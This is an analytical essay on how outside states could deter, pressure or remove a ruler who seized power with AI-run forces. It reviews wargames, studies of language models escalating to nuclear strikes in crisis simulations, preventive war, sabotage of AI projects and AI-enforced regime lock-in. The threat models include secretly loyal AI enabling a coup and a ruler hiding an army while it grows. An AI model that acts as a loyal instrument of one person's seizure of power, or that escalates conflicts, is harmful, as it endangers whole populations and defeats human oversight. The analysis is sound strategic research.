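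Rulers can point to Libya as a reason not to disarm. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and Western governments restored relations with him. In 2011 NATO aircraft bombed his forces during an uprising, and rebels captured and killed him. NATO acted because of a revolt that nobody had foreseen in 2003, and his nuclear programme had been a long way from a bomb, so the case does not show that anyone planned to cheat him. But a ruler deciding whether to disarm would probably give more weight to Gaddafi's death than to the reasons for it.

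Todd Sechser, another political scientist, argued in *Goliath's Curse* (2010) that threats by very powerful states often fail for a related reason. A weak state that expects further demands if it yields may resist even a small one in order to discourage the next. Demands that don't affect the ruler's defences are therefore more likely to work than demands that he disarm or leave. He could release prisoners or let refugees return from a neighbouring country without making himself easier to attack.

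The ruler would also find it hard to reassure others. Patell and Guest study how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that the promise has to hold after the balance of power has changed, when penalties that look severe today may look trivial, and that leaders change or change their minds. A small regime would have both problems, and the second would be worse than for the United States, since the regime's policy could change overnight with one person's mood or health.

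Patell and Guest think that making the feared action difficult or impossible is more likely to work than promising not to take it. A ruler who built only short-range drones, and let inspectors check their batteries and fuel tanks, could defend his border without being able to reach a neighbour's capital. But he would give up the means to punish an attacker and would have to rely entirely on stopping one. Patell and Guest add that outsiders who are unsure whether a threat is real need less reassurance than those who are certain. A poor country with second-hand machines might therefore calm its neighbours fairly easily, while a ruler at the frontier of AI might not be able to.

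### Exile after Pinochet

An exile deal also requires the other party to keep a promise. In 1998 governments adopted the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, and British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, in London on a Spanish warrant. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2018), the political scientist Daniel Krcmaric compared leaders' decisions to flee before and after 1998. Leaders responsible for mass atrocities had gone into exile at almost the same rate as other leaders until that year, but have been about six times less likely to since.

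Krcmaric argues that this is because exile stopped being safe for them. Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, left for Nigeria in 2003 under an agreement that ended a siege of his capital. Nigeria gave him up in 2006, and an international court sentenced him to 50 years in prison. In the invented example, Taylor's case lowers s, the chance that the promise holds, for every ruler who hears about it. Krcmaric also found that some leaders now avoid committing atrocities because they would lose the option of exile. The same courts can therefore restrain a ruler early on and make him harder to remove later.

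Much would depend on how the ruler of an automated regime had seized and kept power. If he had taken over by hacking and killed few people, he might still find a comfortable exile, as Jammeh did despite a much worse record. If his drones had fired on crowds, he would be in Taylor's position, and perhaps a worse one. A dictator can blame a massacre on a general who exceeded his orders, but a ruler who gives the order directly to machines has no general to blame, and the machines may have recorded it.

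Guilty rulers can still leave if a powerful state shelters them. Bashar al-Assad fled to Moscow in December 2024 after nearly fourteen years of atrocities in Syria's civil war, and Russia, which does not belong to the International Criminal Court, took him in. But he left after his army had stopped fighting. An offer of asylum would have to persuade a ruler to leave while his army was still intact, and Krcmaric's research gives little reason to expect that it would.

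### Why soldiers make threats believable

When the ruler makes the threats, he has to persuade others that he would carry them out. Schelling's best-known example of a believable threat is the Western garrison in Berlin during the Cold War. About 12,000 American, British and French troops occupied part of a city that Soviet forces surrounded, and they could not have held it for long. Schelling wrote that they could die in a way that would force their governments to keep fighting.

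Fearon later distinguished two ways of making a threat more convincing. A leader can spend something now that he would not waste on a bluff ("sinking costs"), or arrange to suffer later if he backs down, for example by publicly promising to fight ("tying hands"). Patell and Guest give troop mobilisation as an example of a costly signal that also improves a country's position if war comes.

Sending machines to the border is a weaker sign of commitment than sending soldiers. It costs money, but the ruler can abandon them without facing bereaved families. Lin-Greenberg's players joked about the drone they had lost, and such a loss is clearly no reason to go to war. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) describes another of his exercises, in which players had to plan a show of force after a hostile state launched a long-range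 missile. They could send a crewed B-2 bomber or a similar uncrewed aircraft. Some chose the crewed bomber because it put lives at stake. Many teams asked for both, and Lin-Greenberg interprets the crewed aircraft as a show of resolve and the uncrewed one as a show of capability.

This weakness matters least when the ruler is defending his own rule. Nobody needs proof that a dictator would use his drones to stop foreign soldiers from reaching his palace, because he has nothing to gain by holding back. Threats over lesser matters are easier to doubt. If he threatens to bomb a neighbour's ports unless it lifts an embargo, the neighbour has to guess whether he would start a war he might lose, and owning drones does little to show that he would. The drones may persuade the neighbour that he could carry out the threat, which Lin-Greenberg's players also wanted to show.

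### Tripwires

Schelling's garrison is the classic tripwire, a small force placed so that an attack on it would bring its government into a war. A patron could station a few hundred soldiers in the ruler's capital for this purpose, and the ruler's neighbours could ask a great power to station some on their side of the border.

Dan Reiter and Paul Poast, in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), argue that tripwire forces deter much less than people assume. A small force cannot change the local balance of strength, so an attacker may expect to win quickly and then dare the patron to undo the result. The soldiers' deaths also do not oblige the patron to fight a long war. Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested part of the theory in *The Tripwire Effect* (2023) by asking Americans to react to invented attacks on troops abroad. They found little sign that the deaths made the public much more willing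 to go to war. But public opinion is only one of the pressures that could lead a government into war, and officials may care more than voters do about looking weak. A tripwire also depends on a patron strong enough to retaliate, and Cuba was far too weak to avenge the 32 Cubans who died guarding Maduro.

If dead soldiers do so little to commit a government, wrecked robots should do even less. A patron that replaced its garrison with machines would still help defend the ruler, but it would lose most of what remained of the tripwire. However, the ruler could program his own border drones to strike the capital of any state that destroyed one of them, and that tripwire would not depend on anger or public support.

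### One person's wars

In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Weeks found that dictators were about as cautious as democracies when a civilian elite, such as the leaders of a strong ruling party, could remove them. Personalist leaders started more military conflicts, were more likely to lose their wars and were more likely to stay in office after losing. Leopoldo Galtieri, who headed Argentina's military junta, had to resign within days of the defeat in the Falklands in 1982. Saddam Hussein lost Kuwait in 1991 and ruled Iraq for another twelve years.

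Weeks gives several reasons. The people around a personalist leader owe him their positions and cannot punish him for a failed war, so he risks less by starting one. They are also afraid to tell him his plan is bad. Such leaders have often gained power by violence, and tend to expect it to work.

In an earlier article, *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), Weeks argued that foreign governments take a leader's public threats more seriously when they know that backing down may lose him the confidence of people who can remove him. Leaders of many dictatorships face such a group, but personalist leaders generally don't. A regime that had replaced even its inner circle with AI would have nobody to punish the ruler for bluffing.

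A ruler with automated forces would probably make more threats than most leaders, and other governments would have less reason to believe them. Because he would mean some of them, this could lead to wars that neither side expected.

Weeks's finding that personalist leaders tend to lose wars may not apply to an automated regime. Some of the losses came from bad information and from armies that rulers had weakened for fear of coups, and machines could help with both. An AI adviser has no career to protect and could tell the ruler that an invasion would fail. But he would choose the adviser and could keep adjusting it until it agreed with him. The leaders in Weeks's data also had generals who sometimes argued or stalled, so her findings don't come from regimes like this one.

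### A wargame with machines on both sides

The American research organisation RAND examined deterrence between automated forces in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Its researchers ran a wargame set in a future where China was the strongest power in East Asia and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it. All four had AI and autonomous weapons. The Japanese Sasakawa Peace Foundation published an account of the game later that year.

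The American side began with a cyber-attack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI system, but this had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. The American and Japanese players then held exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to act without human approval, and the Chinese players only watched.

The Chinese side's AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans did not understand the purpose of blockading a single port. When the blockade failed, the Chinese side used submarines to sink an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship, then shot down uncrewed aircraft hunting the submarines. The American and Japanese players responded by sinking a crewed submarine, which caused the first deaths. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, the fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory.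 Had the game continued, the Americans would have considered attacking the Chinese carriers.

Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the researchers had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. She said it became a different game after the deaths. The players had treated uncrewed ships and aircraft as minor targets, and one attack led to another until people were killed. Lin-Greenberg found that losing a drone provokes a milder response than losing a crew, and the RAND game shows how a mild response can make the next attack easier to order.

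RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to unintended escalation in its wargame. Players had also made their systems more or less autonomous to show resolve. The report warned that machines would probably be bad at understanding human signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. It suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, although allies might not see a switch to uncrewed forces as a weaker commitment.

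The mix of people and machines also mattered. According to the Sasakawa account, RAND considered escalation least likely when people decided and machines took the risks, as on the American and Japanese side, and most likely when machines decided and people were at risk, as on the Chinese side. But the more cautious arrangement left the initiative with China.

Losing machines would give the ruler of an automated regime little reason for revenge. But his machines could kill foreign sailors or pilots as quickly as the machines in the game did, which would give their governments plenty of reason for it. Neighbours could lower that risk by enforcing a blockade with uncrewed boats.

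RAND called the report exploratory, and a game in which the players invent their own moves cannot show how likely any outcome is. In early 2023 CSIS ran a more controlled test, a randomised trial of crisis games that varied how far a rival great power had built AI into its forces. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, the rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategies, perhaps because they thought AI mattered less than diplomacy or economic pressure. But none of the players faced a state whose whole army obeyed one person, where the machines could not be a minor detail.

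### Language models under a deadline

A ruler who trusts nobody may ask AI for advice on war and peace, and may let it act for him when he is asleep or out of contact. Researchers have begun to test how language models behave in crises. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) let five models run invented countries without human supervision. A policy brief by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reports that the models escalated in ways that were hard to predict.

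In the most detailed study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, which made 21 games. Each turn, both players predicted the other's move, announced their intended action, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Any nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe than the player intended, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

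Threats usually failed in these games. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level moves, and after 18 per cent of actual nuclear strikes. No player chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Credibility didn't ensure peace either. Opponents usually rated Claude Sonnet 4 credible, but two copies of it used nuclear weapons on each other by the fourth turn, and their game ended on the seventh.

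GPT-5.2 usually held back in Payne's open-ended games against other models, and it lost all four. In games with a deadline, when whichever side was behind would lose, it won six out of eight, often through sudden nuclear escalation. A ruler given an ultimatum likewise stands to lose everything at a fixed time unless he acts. Schelling thought that demands needed deadlines, but Payne's games suggest that a deadline could also prompt a ruler, or the AI advising him, to attack if they saw nothing left to lose. Payne notes that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

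All-out nuclear war happened in three games, and Gemini chose it in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning and a wide campaign of nuclear strikes, respectively, and accidents escalated these to all-out war.

The rules help explain these results. Territory moved towards whichever side escalated further in a turn, so a player that made a concession could expect to lose ground. In some scenarios, backing down also risked driving away a player's allies. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and newer models have since replaced the three tested.

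In September 2026 two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, questioned whether the models were to blame for escalation. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a simulated border dispute between two nuclear states, played by language models that wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. The models found ways out of the crisis, even when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The dispute led to nuclear strikes only when the analysts ordered that side to settle it on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that the goal matters more than the model, but say they ran each version too few times to prove it.

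If they are right, much would depend on what the ruler told his machines to achieve. An instruction to keep foreign troops out of the capital leaves room for a ceasefire, but a frightened dictator would most likely tell them to keep him in power whatever happens, which leaves almost none.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested single decisions instead of whole games. It put 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Gemini chose actual use most often, in under 2 per cent of answers.

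The researchers ran the same scenarios with different countries. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, which of the nine nuclear-armed states is closest to a small regime as outsiders imagine one. The models may have learned this from what people write about North Korea, or they may have inferred that a weak, isolated state needs such threats more. Jensen and colleagues say their design cannot show whether the difference is sensible. An AI that treated an automated regime the same way would push its ruler towards more threats and lead his enemies to expect them.

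The models were also inconsistent. They gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, although only the order of the options changed between runs. A ruler who relied on such a system could not be sure what it would do in a crisis, and his enemies would know even less. All of these studies concern nuclear powers, but a small regime would more probably threaten its neighbours with drones or cyber-attacks, which leaders find easier to order and to forgive.

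### Threats that carry themselves out

The ruler could make his threats more believable by giving up the choice of whether to carry them out. Herman Kahn, another Cold War strategist, compared this to a game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window wins, as long as the other driver sees him do it and has not done the same.

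In *Out of the Loop Again*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested the idea for nuclear threats by asking British members of parliament and members of the public to imagine a crisis over a Russian invasion of Estonia. Respondents found a nuclear threat more credible when an automated system would carry it out than when people would, and were more willing to back down in response. Saying in a survey that one would back down is much easier than giving way to a dictator, but the result supports the ruler's reasoning. It is particularly relevant to him because automation would supply the credibility that Weeks thinks personalist leaders lack.

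A threat to respond automatically deters other states only if they know about it, however. Foreign governments can photograph a garrison but not a setting in the ruler's software. He could publish the rule his machines follow, but then other states would know exactly how far they could go. They could stop ships one kilometre outside the limit, or jam his drones without destroying any. Keeping the rule vague would avoid this, but somebody might cross the line without knowing it was there.

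*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a fictional war in which leaders show their toughness by programming stricter and stricter red lines into their drone fleets. A small violation triggers an excessive response, which crosses another state's red line and triggers another. Leaders who want to stop find it technically difficult and fear looking weak, and the war spreads until it has killed almost everyone. The scenario requires many states with enormous fleets. One small regime could start such a chain only if its patron and its neighbours had automated their responses too.

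A more modest calculation shows the ruler's own problem. Suppose that there are 20 incidents a year on his border, such as a patrol that loses its way or a fishing boat in the wrong place, and that his machines mistake one in 200 for an invasion and retaliate. The chance of an accidental war in any year is

1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 0.10

If a person has to confirm each retaliation and catches nine out of ten mistakes, the chance of an accidental war falls to about 1 per cent a year. But enemies may hope that this person will hesitate. Suppose the yearly chance of a deliberate attack is 5 per cent against the automatic system and 15 per cent against the one with a person. The total chance of war is then about 14 per cent for the automatic system and 16 per cent for the other, so the ruler is slightly safer without the person. With 40 incidents a year instead of 20, the figures become 22 and 17 per cent,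 and he is safer with the person.

His neighbours partly control how many incidents occur. During a crisis they would send more patrols, ships and drones towards his border, so an automatic response would be most likely to go wrong when he needed it to deter them.

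## Does the answer change with the country seized and the time outsiders take?

A ruler who seized the Gambia with imported drones would face a much greater threat of foreign intervention than one who seized the United States. A ruler who is still building machines also becomes harder to remove every month, so an early attack would have a better chance of success than a late one.

### Four countries

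| Country seized | Who could remove the ruler | Who might protect him | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small state with bought machines | Neighbours acting together, or any major power | The state that sold him the machines | The Gambia, Niger, Guinea-Bissau |
| Middle power with its own arms industry | A great power, or a coalition led by one | Military allies and customers for its weapons | Iran in 2026, Ukraine |
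| Nuclear-armed state | Probably nobody from outside | He would hardly need anyone | North Korea |
| State that leads in AI | Other great powers, if they acted early | Weaker states that depend on him | None |

The small state would be the easiest to attack, because it has nowhere to put its workshops out of range and depends on the seller for replacements. The seller's government might protect the ruler, or give him up in exchange for something it wanted more. But outsiders need a reason to attack, as Guinea-Bissau showed, and a ruler with a few thousand short-range drones would frighten nobody outside his region. His neighbours would have the best reason to remove him but would also suffer most of the losses.

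A middle power that made its own weapons could replace its losses and hit distant targets, as Iran did in 2026. An attacker would have to bomb its factories before an invasion had much chance. The middle power's main weakness might be the advanced chips that run its AI, which it would almost certainly have to import.

If the country belonged to an alliance, the states best placed to remove the ruler might be the least willing to try. NATO kept Greece as a member after army officers seized power there in 1967. The regime lasted until 1974, when it backed a coup in Cyprus, Turkey invaded the island, and the Greek army's commanders handed power back to civilians. A ruler with an automated force could survive a similar disaster because he would not depend on commanders who might abandon him.

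Hardly anyone would invade a country whose ruler controlled nuclear weapons. Outsiders could still try sanctions, hacking and offers of exile, but North Korea has withstood decades of sanctions. Outsiders might have their best chance in the first hours of the coup, when some units might still be resisting, as they were in Benin.

The fourth case, seizure of the state that leads a technological revolution, has no precedent. The state's ruler would need no patron, and many smaller governments would depend on him for weapons, software and protection.

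### How fast the force could grow

Suppose that a ruler starts with 10,000 machines and that his force doubles every three months. After t months he has

10,000 × 2^(t/3)

machines. The table applies this to the delays in three past cases. The last column assumes instead that he has one set of factories, which makes 5,000 machines a month, while 5 per cent of the force wears out or breaks down each month.

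| Delay | Doubling every three months | One set of factories |
|---|---|---|
| 41 days, as in the Gambia | about 14,000 (1.4 times) | about 16,000 |
| Nine months, as in Anjouan | 80,000 (8 times) | about 43,000 |
| Three years, roughly as in Haiti | about 41 million (4,000 times) | about 86,000 |

The ruler could not keep doubling his force for three years. He would have to double his factories too, and then the mines, refineries and power stations that supply them. He would have to build half of the 41 million machines in the last three months. At the average of 1,800 dollars per machine that Ukrainian units paid, these would cost about 37 billion dollars, more than Haiti's economy produces in a year. If each machine used two kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, the whole force would need a constant 3.4 gigawatts, many times what Haiti's power stations can supply. Growth would slow as soon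 as one of these inputs ran short.

If factory capacity stays fixed, the force levels off at 100,000 machines, because 5,000 then break down each month and the factories can build only 5,000 replacements. A blockade that cut production by half would halve that limit.

Three months is also a fast doubling time. Ukraine's ground robot missions rose fourfold between January and October 2026, which is one doubling every four and a half months, and Ukraine had hundreds of manufacturers, foreign money and the urgency of war.

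On either assumption, outsiders could tolerate a crisis as long as the one in the Gambia, because the force would grow by about half at most in 41 days. In nine months it would become four to eight times as large. Three years of sanctions like those on Haiti would give the ruler time to build nearly everything his economy could support.

The outsiders can build machines too. If they start with 100 times as many as the ruler and then stop building, he needs about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100) to catch up, which takes about 20 months at three months per doubling. If they double their force every six months, he needs about 40 months, and if they double it as fast as he does, he never catches up.

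Counting machines leaves out their quality, which doesn't depend on steel or electricity the way their number does. Better software could quickly improve every drone, and a ruler with good enough AI might gain more from better software than from another factory.

### Reasons to strike early

As the regime's force grows, an attack becomes less likely to succeed and costs more, so an attack that is worthwhile this year may not be next year. The political scientist Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) how such a shift can cause a war. Patell and Guest point out that in his argument bargaining can fail even when both sides have complete information.

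Suppose that a ruler and his neighbours are in dispute over something worth 100 a year for two years, and that a war would settle it for good. This year the neighbours would win with a probability of 0.8, but next year, once the ruler has more machines, only with 0.3. A war costs them 10. If they attack now, they can expect

0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150

If the outsiders wait, the ruler can give them at most everything this year, which is worth 100. Next year he will concede only what they could expect from fighting him then, which is 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. Waiting is worth at most 120, so they attack. Because of the commitment problem, he cannot credibly promise them more for next year.

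If the outsiders' chance of winning fell only to 0.7, waiting could bring them 100 + 60 = 160, and they would have a reason to negotiate. Outsiders may therefore tolerate a strong ruler whose force has stopped growing and attack a weaker one whose force is growing quickly.

The ruler responds by hiding what he is building. Suppose the neighbours don't know whether he is expanding his force. Waiting is worth 120 to them if he is, and up to 100 + 70 = 170 if he isn't, because their chance of success then stays at 0.8. They attack only if they think it more than 40 per cent likely that he is expanding.

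An innocent ruler can also be above that line. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that Saddam Hussein no longer had. He had been slow to clear up doubts about them, partly because he wanted Iran to keep fearing him.

An army can't deter outsiders who don't know it exists, so a guilty ruler would do best to hide his army while it was small and reveal it once it was large enough to defend him.

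Advanced AI might make it easier to build an army in secret. Forethought notes that building an army today is slow and visible because it takes many people, any of whom might talk. If AI designed the weapons and robots made them, few people would need to know. General-purpose factories could also switch to weapons quickly, so inspectors would have to check what a factory could make as well as what it was making. But satellites can still detect new buildings and power lines, and customs records and shipping data would show unusual imports. A small state that bought its machines abroad would have the most trouble hiding them, because the seller would know how many the state had bought.

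Governments have often considered preventive attacks without carrying them out. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025), but it did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. By contrast, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. China was much more dangerous to attack, which probably explains part of the difference. This suggests that outsiders would be quicker to strike a small automated regime than a large one, even though the large one would be the greater threat.

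### A coup in the state that leads in AI

Forethought warns that coup leaders in the frontier AI state (the United States in 2025, possibly China later) could go on to control the rest of the world because of the amount of work AI could do. If AI became as efficient as the human brain, a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030, each doing at least a month's thinking in a day. A single AI project could then contribute more to military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and whoever controlled it would soon have weapons that no other state could match.

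For this to happen, the lead would have to last long enough for the ruler to turn designs into weapons, and the weapons would have to protect him from retaliation. Patell and Guest discuss the second condition in terms of a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get one's way across all levers of power indefinitely. They say it is not at all clear that such an advantage is possible, because the leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept, which would take several difficult technical achievements at once.

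Limits on factories and materials would also constrain the leader, but later, because the United States and China have far more industry than Haiti. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably lead to explosive industrial growth. If robots built the factories and mined the ore, industrial output might keep doubling rapidly for several years.

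In the same work, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how this would shorten the time governments have to react. They imagine the technological progress of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years, which would have shortened the Cuban missile crisis to 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if the Americans had had to decide within twenty-four hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course. On the same scale, the Gambian crisis would have lasted about four days, hardly long enough for West African presidents to meet and agree on a position. A ruler's AI would speed up his research, but summit meetings and parliamentary votes would take about as long as they do now.

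The coup might also reduce the country's lead. Researchers could flee, allied governments could cut off the supply of specialised equipment, and a ruler who had damaged his own armed forces would need time to repair them. The rest of the world produces about three quarters of global output, so a united opposition would have ample resources. But it would be difficult to unite, because the ruler could offer any one government a better deal than its neighbours got.

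### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect other states to sabotage any AI project that seemed close to giving one state control over the others, or likely to escape human control, before they know whether such a ruler could dominate them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

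In their example of how an attack would escalate, a rival first spies on the developer's messages and staff. It then secretly sabotages the project, for instance by having an insider tamper with the training data or by making chips fail more often. They compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. If that isn't enough, the rival openly hacks the cooling systems or nearby power plants, and finally bombs the data centres or threatens targets unrelated to AI. They think bombing would probably be unnecessary.

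Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that a state couldn't protect itself by hardening its data centres. No defence can reliably stop hypersonic missiles from hitting buildings above ground. Building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long and raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Hackers and disloyal employees could still reach it afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify data centres, so that each side stays vulnerable, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. They also want states to build data centres far from cities and open them to inspection, so that rivals could tell a dangerous project from an ordinary online service.

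Critics doubt that such threats would deter anyone. In a RAND commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected that under nuclear deterrence states threaten to retaliate for an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to attack preventively. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that rivals would find it hard to know when a project had become dangerous, and that sabotage might only delay it. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of a wide range of views on how likely preventive conflict is. They also fault a later article by Hendrycks for assuming that states cannot trust each other with very powerful AI, without considering how a leading state might earn some trust.

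Some of these doubts are easier to weigh with numbers. Suppose that a rival has a 70 per cent chance of noticing the project in time, a 50 per cent chance of daring to attack it, and a 60 per cent chance of doing lasting damage. The chance that it stops the project is

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.21

If three such rivals acted independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.79³ ≈ 0.51. That might deter a cautious government but not someone who expects to rule the world if he succeeds. The rivals would not be independent, though, because each would hope that another took the risk.

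A coup raises problems that MAIM was not designed for. Sabotaging a training run does little good if the ruler seized power with AI that had already finished training. He could also have copied it to many places. Bombing data centres would still reduce the number of copies he could run, but by then he would have an army to respond with. If the AI had been secretly loyal to him, foreign governments might have seen nothing unusual until the day of the coup.

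Fear of sabotage might also make a coup more likely. Forethought warns that governments facing a severe foreign threat may rush to deploy military AI without safeguards against one person taking control of it. Rivals who openly prepared to attack a country's AI projects would create that kind of threat.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM works only if rational actors hold the dangerous AI. They would try to keep advanced chips away from rogue regimes altogether, so they would recommend stopping a small state's new dictator from obtaining the technology.

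### Attacks on data centres in 2026

States attacked data centres several times in 2026, though in ordinary wars and not to stop anyone dominating AI. In March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain, according to Mint's *Decoded*. Water from the fire-suppression systems added to the damage. In September, Amazon said it could not recover data stored only at two of the sites, although most customers had resumed work elsewhere.

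On 23 September a Russian attack damaged a data centre in Kyiv and disrupted the internet for around 100,000 households. The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* reports that Ukrainian drones then struck five Russian sites between 8 and 18 October. Three belonged to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, one to the social network VK, and one, still under construction, to Sberbank, the country's largest bank. The Yandex site in Kaluga has a capacity of 63 megawatts and more than 3,800 server racks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. The Russian state news agency TASS confirmed that the attack had completely disabled several of the site's modules.

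These attacks support the claim that large data centres are easy to hit, since slow drones were enough. The lost equipment is also hard to replace. Mint reports that the three Yandex sites housed supercomputers with Nvidia processors. Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă* reports that Oleg Shakirov, a cybersecurity researcher, told Politico that Russia has to import most of the equipment it needs. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) adds that Russia's AI industry was already struggling to get enough chips and electricity. Mint nevertheless calls the long-term effect uncertain.

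Much of the damaged sites' work moved elsewhere. The Ukrainian hosting company MiroHost lost its Kyiv data centre on 23 September, but only about one customer in twenty was affected because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, according to Chris Stokel-Walker's article in *Scientific American*. The October strikes seemed at first to have silenced Russia's online bots, but the internet company Cloudflare found that their traffic had moved to other hosts. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services* explains that Ukraine can move services abroad because much of its digital infrastructure runs on Amazon's cloud. Russia, however, has cut itself off from Western companies, and its allies have little computing capacity to offer.

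A small automated regime would probably be in Russia's position or a worse one, since few foreign companies would host the software that ran a dictator's army. Its ruler could put as much of the software as possible on the machines themselves, and could pay a patron to host the rest. The patron could then switch that software off, but an attacker would have to bomb the patron's territory to destroy the computers running it.

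Russia and Ukraine's attacks on each other's data centres count against the hope that shared vulnerability keeps both sides from attacking. A Russian war blogger wrote that the two countries had treated data centres as an informal red line until Russia crossed it. Russia had more to lose. A former head of Yandex's Ukrainian branch estimated that about 80 per cent of Russia's data centres are in or around Moscow, within range of Ukrainian drones. Tetiana Trach of the Institute for the Study of War told the Kyiv Independent that Russia seemed willing to accept the risk. But the two countries had been at war for more than four years, and attacking a rival's data centres in peacetime would be a much bigger step.

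The historian Phillips O'Brien, in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, predicts that governments will attack data centres in conflicts short of war as they learn how much depends on them. The law would not be much of an obstacle to attacking an automated regime's data centres. Kubo Macak, an expert on the laws of war, told Politico that a data centre is a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military operations and destroying it brings a concrete military advantage. Most of the sites hit in 2026 mainly served civilians, which is why Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI thinks the attacks on them probably broke the law. A data centre used to command an army of drones would meet both conditions more easily, though it might also support the country's hospitals and banks.

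### Rivals as a limit on tyranny

If outsiders did nothing, the regime might still fall eventually. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked why twentieth-century totalitarian states had ended. Nazi Germany lost a war. In the Soviet Union and China, the founders' successors gradually lost faith in the system and relaxed it. Caplan argued that foreign countries mattered in both cases, because they could defeat a totalitarian state or show its leaders that free countries were richer. He therefore worried most about a totalitarian world government, which would have no rivals to defeat it or to be compared with. His personal guess was that there is a 5 per cent chance of one emerging within the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand more.

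Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that a ruler could solve the problem of succession by training AI systems to hold his values and govern after he died. Many copies could check each other for errors, so that the values did not drift. With loyal machines to prevent revolts as well, they argue, a regime could last for millions of years as long as no outside power could defeat it. They add that it would not have to conquer the world, because it would be just as secure if most of the great powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

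On this account, rivals become more important as AI removes the other causes of collapse. The example of richer neighbours helped to wear down Soviet leaders' confidence over decades, but it would have no effect on an AI built to keep the same values forever. Rivals would then have to rely on force or economic strength.

Rivals don't always bring down a regime, even one with human leaders. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, although South Korea is now many times richer. China has protected it, and its neighbours have judged that a war would not be worth the losses. A small automated regime with a reliable patron could survive in the same way, and deals between the great powers could protect others.

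Waiting would favour the outsiders if their economies grew faster than the ruler's. Suppose that AI lets the richest countries double their output every year, while an isolated regime doubles its output every two years. After ten years, their output would have grown 1,024-fold and the regime's 32-fold, making them 32 times richer relative to the regime than at the start. They could then wait until removing the ruler took only a small share of their resources, and Powell's argument would apply to him instead. In 1941, after the United States cut off Japan's oil, Japanese leaders attacked partly because they expected to grow weaker every month they waited. A ruler whose machines were wearing out under a blockade would have a similar reason to use them while he could.
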